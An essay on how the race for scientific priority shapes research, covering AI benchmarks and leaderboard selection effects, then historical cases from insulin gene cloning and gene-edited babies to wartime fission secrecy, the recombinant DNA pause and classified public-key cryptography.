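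Koch and Peterson point to other causes besides benchmarks. Neural networks benefited more than other methods from graphics chips and large datasets, and companies such as Google and Facebook had plenty of both. Companies also preferred the predictable gains from making networks bigger to the uncertain gains from new ideas. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep learning and benchmarks strengthened each other. Large networks did best on tests of accuracy, and there was little else to judge them by because nobody could easily see how they worked.

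Researchers may instead have dropped the other methods because they were worse, and the publication counts cannot rule this out. Later progress partly supports this explanation, since today's most capable systems descend from the methods that won. But the early lead brought those methods most of the field's money and talent, so nobody knows how far the alternatives would have gone with similar support.

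### What researchers value and what they think others value

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied what machine-learning researchers present as the merits of their work. They annotated over 3,500 sentences from the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They found performance presented as a merit in 96 papers and novelty in 77. Only 15 papers explained how the project related to a need in society. Two mentioned possible harm, and only one of those discussed it.

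This sample suits the question because citations show what the field rewards. But the papers predate 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began asking authors for a statement on the wider effects of their work. The reasons authors give reviewers for a project may also differ from their reasons for choosing it.

Many researchers were unhappy with these priorities. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. A large majority agreed that "the field focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks". According to The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree and where they don't*, 72 percent thought the field focused too much on making models larger.

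The respondents also greatly overestimated how much their colleagues believed in benchmarks. Michael and colleagues point out that a young researcher may avoid a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers not to value it. Like the structural biologists who feared being scooped more than they needed to, she acts on a mistaken idea of what her field rewards. A field can therefore keep pursuing benchmark scores even though most of its members would prefer something else.

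Only 327 people answered the survey, about 5 percent of those who qualified, and Americans were heavily overrepresented. It also took place some months before the release of ChatGPT. Only 17 percent of respondents thought that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field, and the progress of language models since then has probably changed some of their views.

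Researchers have continued to criticize the pursuit of record scores. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, argued that it crowds out collaboration with other disciplines. *Position* (2026) calls on the field to value ideas above small gains on a leaderboard, partly because a ranking may depend on the choice of test or on random variation between training runs.

### Climbing a leaderboard without a better model

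If a high rank brings prestige, developers have a reason to pursue the rank itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

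This practice raises a score even if none of the versions is better than the others. If all 27 were equally good and their measured scores varied by chance around the true value, the highest would on average be about two standard deviations above it. A competitor who submitted only one model would on average get a score equal to the true value.

Large companies also received more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the user comparisons, while 83 models with openly available weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) had together received about 30 percent. In their experiments, training on Arena data greatly improved results on questions of the same kind. The website's operators rejected the accusation of unfairness and said that all developers were welcome to submit more models. Some of the researchers worked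 for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome, but publishing only the best of many attempts gives a statistical advantage regardless of that interest.

### Two targets that fell quickly

Some researchers have tried to use the appeal of benchmarks to steer the field in a new direction. François Chollet, an AI researcher who told Koch and Peterson that the field would explore new ideas once larger models stopped bringing improvements, published a set of visual puzzles in 2019 to reward learning from very few examples. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of the games.

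When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50 percent, according to a revised version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent, the Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That score used the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test's games, and is the one to compare with other models' scores. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

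FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch added Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not exactly comparable because Epoch had meanwhile corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43. Some of the early failures may have been due to faulty problems.

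OpenAI clearly valued these targets, since it announced both results when it launched Astra and had paid for much of the creation of FrontierMath. But a score can rise quickly even if nobody is working towards it. One model set both records, in games and in advanced mathematics, as one would expect if its general ability had improved. Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks just beyond current systems, so a single general advance can let a model solve most of a test. And companies have commercial reasons to make models better at long chains of reasoning, since customers pay for the same skill in programming.

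Researchers can detect work aimed at a particular test by writing a second test just like it. Zhang and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), using new problems that matched a popular benchmark in style and difficulty. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both, so their skill was real. This method cannot show why a company wanted the skill. That would require something like Hill and Stein's comparison with the structural-genomics groups, applied to similar abilities of similar commercial value, only some of which have a famous test.

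### What gets less work

Safety is at a disadvantage in this system because it is hard to be the first to achieve it. One win shows that a program can beat a Go champion, but no number of successes shows that a system will never help someone build a weapon, since the next user may find a way around its safeguards. A developer who prevents an accident may also be unable to show that it would have happened.

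The best-known count of safety research, *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, found about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. The yearly number about quadrupled over that period. The count ends before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject, so the share may have changed since. It also depends on how safety is defined and misses work that companies never publish. The low share does not show that a lack of famous tests holds safety research back, because capabilities bring in more revenue as well as more prestige.

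The major awards have mostly honoured capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for deep learning. The 2024 award went to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. That year, Hinton also shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the chemistry prize for predicting the shapes of proteins.

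The results of Jin and colleagues suggest that such awards should draw more people into these topics, though deep learning was so crowded by 2018 that a prize can hardly have made much difference. The awards may also have given the winners more freedom. Bengio later moved much of his research to AI safety, in the way that Fields medallists move into distant fields, and he and Hinton now warn the public about the dangers of AI. People listen partly because of the standing the two earned by building capabilities.

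### The case for benchmarks

Researchers without shared tests may spend their time on arguments nobody can settle, as AI researchers did before the speech contests. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away so that nobody could adapt a program to it. The field of machine learning advanced even though its researchers put the data on the internet and competed on it for years.

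Benchmarks can also direct prestige towards useful work. Since 1994, structural biologists have run CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that other scientists have determined but not yet published. Nobody can look up the answers, so a good score is hard to fake. DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018, and its successor did so well in 2020 that biologists quickly accepted it as a major advance. DeepMind was looking for recognition, and it worked on a problem that mattered to medicine partly because biologists had built a fair test for it.

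The same attraction can draw researchers to safety work. Around 2020 many researchers were publishing ways to protect image-recognition programs from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool them. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran a standard set of attacks on more than 50 of the protected programs, and all but one were less secure than their developers had reported. Croce, Hein and others then set up a public leaderboard, RobustBench, so researchers could earn credit for defences that survived the same attacks.

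Safety benchmarks can also reward work on general capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on many safety benchmarks with their general abilities and found that the two often rose together. A developer could therefore claim progress on safety after only building a more capable model. The paper recommended that safety researchers concentrate on measures that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

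## Have races to be first led scientists past safety limits?

The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein studied rushed their work, but they had no rule for how careful to be. A safety limit sets in advance how far scientists may go. Three cases help show whether the wish to be first pushes people past such limits: the race to clone the insulin gene, the first gene-edited babies, and two rival studies of bird flu.

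### The insulin gene

In the 1970s diabetics injected insulin from animals, which often caused allergic reactions. Scientists hoped to make human insulin in bacteria using recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms. The race began in May 1976, when the drug company Eli Lilly invited several research teams to a meeting, according to the diabetes charity JDRF's *Genetically Engineered Human Insulin Created*. Lilly, the main American producer of insulin, also signed contracts with competing institutions, as Genentech's *Cloning Insulin* recounts. The rivals included a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard, and a team at the City of Hope hospital working with the new company Genentech. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reported that the winner would gain lucrative drug-company contracts and probably a Nobel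 Prize.

Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 because they feared making dangerous microbes. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety rules for the research it funded. Scientists used small rings of DNA called plasmids to carry genes into bacteria, and the rules allowed only plasmids that the NIH had certified as safe.

The UCSF team wanted to use a new plasmid, pBR322, which worked better than the certified ones. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, an NIH committee provisionally approved pBR322 in mid-January 1977, but the director still had to certify it. The laboratory heard about the approval by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, apparently thought this meant he could use the plasmid, and began work on the rat insulin gene. A colleague made the same mistake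 with a different gene.

Ullrich and others learned of the error at a laboratory meeting on 4 February. They made no new clones, but they kept growing and examining the ones they had. On 2 March Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene, the first gene anyone had cloned from a mammal. William Rutter, the head of Ullrich's department, discussed the breach informally with an NIH official, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The NIH certified another plasmid on 18 April. The team said it had repeated the work with that plasmid, and it submitted a paper to *Science* three weeks later. At a triumphant press conference in May, the laboratory directors did not mention the breach.

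The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists wondered how the group had finished so quickly under such strict rules. By then Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, had revealed the breach in a 30 September article. The Senate held hearings in November, and the university and the NIH investigated, but neither took further action.

Much of the evidence about motive comes from a patent suit that the university brought against Lilly in 1990. The trial judge ruled in 1995 that the team's first use of pBR322 might have been an honest mistake, but that the team had knowingly broken the rules after 4 February. He also found that the published data came from the forbidden plasmid, based on a comparison of DNA sequences by Gilbert, the Harvard rival. According to the records, Howard Goodman, the head of Ullrich's laboratory, called Lilly a week after the cloning succeeded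 and met Genentech three days later. Goodman's notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge concluded that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the results.

The notes are strong evidence that money mattered in March. They are weaker evidence about January and February, when the team started and continued using the plasmid, because the recorded talks with companies came later. But Lilly had made its interest clear in 1976, so the scientists may have had money in mind all along. The first team to clone the gene could expect the *Science* paper, the prestige and the commercial offers together, and nobody can now tell how much each mattered.

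Rivalry probably contributed both to the mistake and to the decision to continue. Laboratories passed on news of NIH decisions by telephone partly because they were in a hurry. Cook-Deegan contrasts this day-by-day competition with the NIH committee's quarterly meetings. If the team had stopped on 4 February, it would have waited about ten weeks for the next plasmid. That delay would have mattered little without rivals, but Harvard was working on the same gene and could have finished first.

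The Harvard team was under the same pressure but took much longer to do similar experiments. In 1978 Gilbert tried to isolate the human insulin gene at Porton Down, a high-security laboratory in England, because of the restrictions at home. He had only one chance, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene*. Rat DNA contaminated the samples, and the team got rat insulin again, as The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reported.

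It is less clear whether UCSF came first because it broke the rules. The trial judge thought the university might have lost the race to the patent office if it had obeyed them. In *Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), the Federal Circuit dismissed this as "unfounded speculation" and reversed the judge's ruling that the patent was unenforceable. It still held the disputed claims invalid because the university had described the rat gene but also claimed the human one.

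The breach hurt nobody, and data from May 1977 showed that pBR322 was safer than the alternatives. The people responsible also suffered little harm. Ullrich went on to a successful career at Genentech, and Rutter co-founded another biotechnology company, Chiron. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School fared worse, although he hadn't broken the safety rules. The NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months over a missing document, until investigators cleared him.

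The breach posed the largest risk to other biologists. Congress was considering strict laws on their research in the spring of 1977, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have made it more likely to pass one.

### Gene-edited babies

Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the NIH rules more flagrantly. In July 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told both that he would not use it. His university's ethics committee had asked for outside experts to review the plan, but according to Cook-Deegan, Cline resisted because he wanted to keep his ideas secret from competitors. The committee rejected the plan the day after he finished treating the second patient.

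Cline said that he had acted in his patients' interests. Cook-Deegan doubts it, given the lies and the lack of any animal test of the treatment in the form Cline used. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

Rivals helped to expose both American breaches. An NIH scientist who was also interested in gene therapy heard rumours about Cline and told a colleague, who confronted Cline. Gilbert's evidence did much to persuade the judge in the insulin case. Competition can tempt scientists to break rules, but it also gives their rivals a reason to check up on them.

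The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui went much further. In November 2018, at a conference in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third baby was born later.

Many laboratories already had the editing tool, CRISPR, but the organisers of an international summit had declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies before the safety and ethical questions were settled. As long as other scientists respected this, anyone who ignored it could become famous for being first. The UCSF team had broken a rule to get a result that others could reach lawfully, whereas He Jiankui's achievement was itself something other scientists had agreed not to do.

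Shortly before the conference, he told the Associated Press that he felt a strong responsibility not just to make a first but also to make it an example. Chinese investigators found that he had acted "for the pursuit of personal fame", according to Sixth Tone. The court that convicted him in December 2019 referred to "personal fame and gain", Chemistry World reported.

No official body in the insulin or bird flu cases named prestige as a motive so plainly. But the trial was private and the defendants pleaded guilty, so outsiders cannot check the evidence. The authorities also had a reason to blame one man's ambition rather than their own supervision. The word "gain" also suggests that money played a part.

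Nobody has identified another team that was close to doing the same thing when He Jiankui crossed this limit. He may have feared an unknown rival, like the scientists in Hill and Stein's model, but haste does not explain this case well, because waiting a few months would not have made the experiment lawful. He forged the ethics review, and the doctors who implanted the embryos did not know that he had edited them, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*.

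The court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. BioNews' *Chinese scientist who created genome edited babies jailed* reported that all three are banned for life from working in assisted reproduction. Any history of the subject will name He Jiankui as the first, but he gained very little prestige among his peers.

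The three children live with risks they could not consent to. Chen Bingzhong, a former head of a Chinese health-education institute, warned in Radio Free Asia's *China Jails Scientist Who Gene-Edited Babies, Two Medical Researchers* that the children could face unexpected physical changes later in life.

The punishment did not end interest in the idea. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos, though he said he would wait for official approval. Russia's health ministry called the plan premature. He could no longer be first, so the priority rule does not explain his interest well, unless he hoped for credit as the first to do it openly and with permission.

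He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to gene-editing research. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, an American start-up, had raised $30 million to develop embryo editing. The company said it would first establish whether the technique could be made safe. The same year, three professional and industry groups called for a ten-year international moratorium. By the end of 2025, nobody had confirmed another birth from an edited embryo.

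### Bird flu

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each had a paper on a form of H5N1, or a virus derived from it, that could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for humans.

Enserink's *Two rivals, two strategies* quotes a colleague who called the two men competitors and rivals, but "in a healthy way". They often spoke in the same conference sessions. Both had worked on flu for more than a decade and wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic. A friend of Fouchier's said it was no accident that both had made major findings.

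Neither man broke a safety limit by doing the experiments, because no existing limit prohibited them. An earlier expert panel had looked closely at laboratory safety, but one member, the virologist Robert Webster, recalled in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that worries about deliberate misuse "didn't really surface". Those worries emerged in September 2011, when Fouchier presented his results at a conference.

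The dispute was therefore about publication. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. Ingham and Hautefeuille (2011) reported in *Scientists fight back in 'mutant flu' research row* that this was believed to be the board's first such request, and that leading virologists warned of censorship. In January 2012 both teams joined other flu researchers in a voluntary pause on this kind of experiment, so neither gained on the other. The pause was planned to last 60 days but lasted about a year.

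After studying the revised papers, the board changed its mind on 30 March. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's, according to a statement by the NIH director in TheBlaze's *Scientists granted rights to publish bird flu study with possible pandemic implications* (2012).

Fouchier faced another obstacle because the Dutch government held that he needed an export permit to send his paper abroad, under rules meant for weapons technology. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he considered this censorship and said he would submit the paper without a permit. But he applied for one on 24 April, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012), and the government granted it within days. Kawaoka's paper appeared online on 2 May and Fouchier's in June. *Science* had hoped to publish at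 the same time as *Nature*, as the Red Deer Advocate's *Controversial bird flu study ready to fly* noted, which would have left neither man first.

Fouchier came close to breaking a law, and he said he was acting on principle, because a permit would set a precedent for government control of basic science. The race to publish first may even have pushed him toward obeying the law, since his rival's paper was about to appear and applying for the permit was probably the quickest way to get his own into print. This is a guess about his motives, but a scientist in a hurry will sometimes find it faster to comply.

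Both men cared about where they published. Kawaoka refused to speak to reporters, and his dean explained that Kawaoka did not want to endanger the *Nature* paper. But this does not show that either man took a risk in the laboratory to be first. Both had public funding and were studying a question that health officials also wanted answered, so each would probably have done the experiment without the other. Neither, then, could have prevented the result by abstaining alone.

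The researchers lost about a year of work. Nobody has traced an outbreak to either study, but if the virus had escaped or someone had misused the results, the public could have been harmed by a risk it had no part in accepting.

### Races without a known breach

These cases are well known because something went wrong or seemed about to, so they cannot show how often races lead scientists past a limit. Cook-Deegan, writing about twenty years after the insulin race, knew of no violation of the voluntary pause that began in 1974. He knew of only two violations of the NIH rules that followed, UCSF's and Cline's. Many laboratories were racing to clone genes in those years, which suggests that most complied. But some breaches may have gone undiscovered. UCSF's safety committee learned about pBR322 only because its chairman heard rumours from a technician.

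The team that won the race to produce human insulin is not known to have broken any safety rules. The City of Hope and Genentech scientists succeeded in the summer of 1978 with a gene they had built chemically. The NIH rules were much looser for synthetic DNA than for genes taken from human cells, so their method gave them an advantage. The public Human Genome Project and the company Celera also raced from 1998 to 2000 without a known safety violation, although sequencing DNA poses few dangers that would require limits.

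Covid-19 vaccines are a harder test, because in 2020 developers had strong reasons to hurry and a bad vaccine could have injured millions of people. In August, Russia approved a vaccine before its large trial and announced it as the world's first. Its developers named it Sputnik V, after the satellite with which the Soviet Union beat the United States into space, so national prestige was very likely part of the reason for the early approval. In September, nine Western companies promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. They also wanted to be first, but they had to satisfy regulators who could refuse them.

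To estimate how often races lead scientists to breach safety limits, researchers would need a list of races compiled before their outcomes were known, and inspections of both the losing and winning teams. Hill and Stein could find their races in the Protein Data Bank, but no comparable archive records safety breaches.

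## What happened to the credit of scientists who held back?

A scientist may win a race by breaking a safety limit, but if she holds back, she may lose the credit for work she has finished or nearly finished. Physicists took this risk when they kept nuclear research secret around the Second World War, and so did biologists who postponed gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s. Mathematicians at a British intelligence agency had no choice because their employer forbade them to publish. Most recently, biologists have given up the goal of building "mirror" bacteria before anyone has reached it.

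### Nuclear fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep nuclear research secret before anyone knew how to make a bomb. In 1933 he thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, strikes an atom and frees two more neutrons, which strike further atoms. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

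The idea of keeping results secret became urgent in January 1939, when physicists learned of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. A chain reaction would be possible if each split atom released enough neutrons. Enrico Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia University in New York tried to find out whether it did, as did Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject and that he would cable if they decided to. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission, as he thought every nuclear laboratory was, but he didn't suggest keeping the work secret. The French heard nothing more for weeks, and in March they reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

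The Columbia group had found the same thing. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then persuaded Fermi to have the journal delay them. At the end of the month, Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish their priority, but the journals would not print them until it was certain they could do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists, a group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* supported the plan.

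Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that a secret known in four countries could be kept from Germany. They also feared that others would publish and overshadow them, which might cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep the agreement, especially since its only sponsors seemed to be two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or another leading physicist might have been more convincing. An American news agency had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French discovery, so the discovery no longer seemed secret. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, gives only one reason for the refusal, a letter that had appeared in the *Physical Review*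 before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart's longer list is more convincing because he drew on letters and the recollections of the French team.

Szilard had argued that the French would suffer if they published alone, because Columbia could read their results and they could not read Columbia's. This is correct if the aim is to learn how to build something, but the side that stays silent loses credit. The plan tried to remove this conflict by having journals record dates. A date helps an author only if colleagues later honour it, however, and the French had no reason to be sure that their colleagues would.

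The Columbia physicists stopped holding back their papers and had them printed. In late April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom (the correct figure is about 2.5), which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and according to Weart, the publication set off official research programmes in both countries.

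After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most Americans continued. Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the journal not to print it. The editor, Tate (1940), sent him a card confirming that he had forwarded the manuscript, which gave Szilard a record of the submission. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon could be used in a reactor, but he agreed after a senior colleague at Columbia took Szilard's side. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for a chain reaction, not realising that he had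 described the easiest route to a bomb.

In the spring of 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin turned these individual favours into a system. He proposed a National Research Council committee to review papers of possible military interest and became head of its uranium group. Journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about printing, and he circulated them to the group and told the editors whether to print them. Participation was voluntary. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The Smyth Report praised the scientists' "complete cooperation" and expressed the hope that publication after the war would give them proper professional credit.

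The discoverers of plutonium kept their credit. In January and March 1941, Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl, working in different combinations at Berkeley, sent the *Physical Review* two letters on the creation of element 94, later named plutonium. The journal printed them in April 1946. A footnote to the first, Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues' *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (1946), records that it was received on 28 January 1941 and "was voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". The two were among 18 withheld papers that Tate sent to the printer that spring, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). He had consulted all the authors, who were in favour. Turner's paper appeared in the same issue.

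Seaborg and McMillan clearly kept their priority despite five years of silence, and they shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The dated letters were probably not the only reason for the prize, which was for their work on the elements beyond uranium in general. McMillan had published the discovery of the first of these, neptunium, in June 1940, and British scientists protested at the time that the paper was too revealing. The Smyth Report had also made plutonium famous eight months before the letters came out.

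A committee like Breit's can protect authors' credit and keep the details of their work secret, but it cannot hide that a whole field has stopped publishing. Ball (2004) writes in *Out in the open* that Soviet scientists concluded from the disappearance of fission papers that the Americans were building a bomb. He gives no source, but a well-known case is consistent with the claim. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission, found nothing on the subject, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Soviet spies were already reporting on the British project, so the missing papers were at most one of several clues. They revealed that the Americans were working on something, but not how.

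### Recombinant DNA

Time's *Doomsday* compared biologists' 1974 call for a pause in their own research to the physicists' appeal of 1939. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the call, had already paused his work once on his own.

Around 1970 Berg's laboratory was learning to join DNA from different organisms. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. If the bacteria copied the foreign genes as they multiplied, she would have cloned them. In the summer of 1971 she described the plan at a course on Long Island. The instructor, Robert Pollack, feared the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people and urged Berg to stop.

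Berg saw no real danger at first. That October, a researcher in his laboratory joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube, the first such combination from unrelated species. In the winter, Berg decided that nobody in his group would put it into living cells. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that in June 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a much easier way to join DNA, using an enzyme from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco. Mertz could then have become the first person to clone a gene. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried, she said that she had sterilised the molecules instead.

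Others used her method. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was down the hall from Berg's, discussed it in November 1972. By March 1973 they had joined genes from related bacteria and copied them in *E. coli*. Berg's own student John Morrow then proposed cloning DNA from a frog, which seemed much less dangerous than a tumour virus. By October he, Boyer and Cohen had become the first to clone animal genes in bacteria. Berg learned of the experiment only after it was finished, and was upset that his group had lost priority.

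Nobody broke Berg's pause. His rivals did a similar experiment with safer materials and earned the credit for the more general achievement, cloning. Yi concludes that the pause unintentionally gave them their opportunity. It may not have been the only reason they were first, since Cohen had a plasmid well suited to the experiment and Berg's group was mainly interested in viruses.

The 1974 pause was different because it applied to everyone. On 26 July, Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,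 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California, and they agreed that most of the work could resume under strict rules.

The pause lasted about seven months, and there is no sign that anyone lost a discovery to a rival because of it. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg recalls consternation and impatience, and says the scientists acted at "considerable cost to their own scientific interests". He thinks they gained the public's trust in return, which helped them avoid restrictive laws. He was defending his own decision, but Congress did consider such laws and never passed one. The experiments turned out to be far safer than people had feared. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* notes that James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret his support. According to the history of science magazine *Distillations*,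 Berg told an interviewer in 1977 that the pause had been right at the time but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

The moratorium covered experiments but not patents. A manager at Stanford read about the frog experiment in *The New York Times* and persuaded Cohen to patent the method. American law gives inventors only a year to apply after they publish, so Stanford filed in November 1974, during the moratorium. The application named only Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Morrow and another collaborator, Robert Helling, refused to sign statements that they were not inventors, and Helling wrote that any fair list would also include Mertz. None of the three was legally recognized as an inventor. The patents earned the two universities more than $200 million.

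Berg received half of the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on nucleic acids, particularly recombinant DNA. Walter Gilbert, whose Harvard team had competed in the insulin race, shared the other half with Frederick Sanger for methods of sequencing DNA. Boyer and Cohen never won a Nobel Prize. The official citation mentions only the science, so Berg's prize is not clear evidence that restraint was rewarded. His group had already joined DNA from different species when he halted the work, and it published that result in 1972, so he kept the credit for one important step while giving up the next.

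Mertz was less established. She told an interviewer in 1977 that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery benefited it, and she wanted nothing more to do with recombinant DNA. After her doctorate she moved to England to study tumour viruses by other methods, and she later became a professor at the University of Wisconsin. Historians know her as the student who could have cloned the first gene, but most textbooks credit Cohen and Boyer.

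### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and governments went to great trouble to deliver keys safely. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that sharing a secret key was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one secret for unlocking them. This idea, public-key cryptography, now helps protect internet payments.

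Ellis had no practical way to do it. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician, found one in 1973, soon after joining the agency. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides the result by N, and transmits the remainder. Someone who knows p and q can recover the message easily. Nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find p and q from N. In 1974 a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related method that lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear.

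GCHQ classified all three discoveries and made little use of them. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. The next year, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a more general version of Cocks's method, in which the power need not be N. Neither group knew of the British work. Cryptographers call the two methods Diffie–Hellman and RSA, after the people who published them.

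According to Simon Singh's history *The Code Book* (1999), Williamson wanted to go public to stop the Americans from patenting the idea, but his managers overruled him. GCHQ acknowledged the work in December 1997, 24 years after Cocks's discovery and a few weeks after Ellis had died. Histories now routinely mention the three men, and the Royal Society elected Cocks a fellow in 2015. But the Turing Award went to Rivest, Shamir and Adleman for 2002 and to Diffie and Hellman for 2015. Ignorance of the British work cannot explain these awards, because it was already public when they were made.

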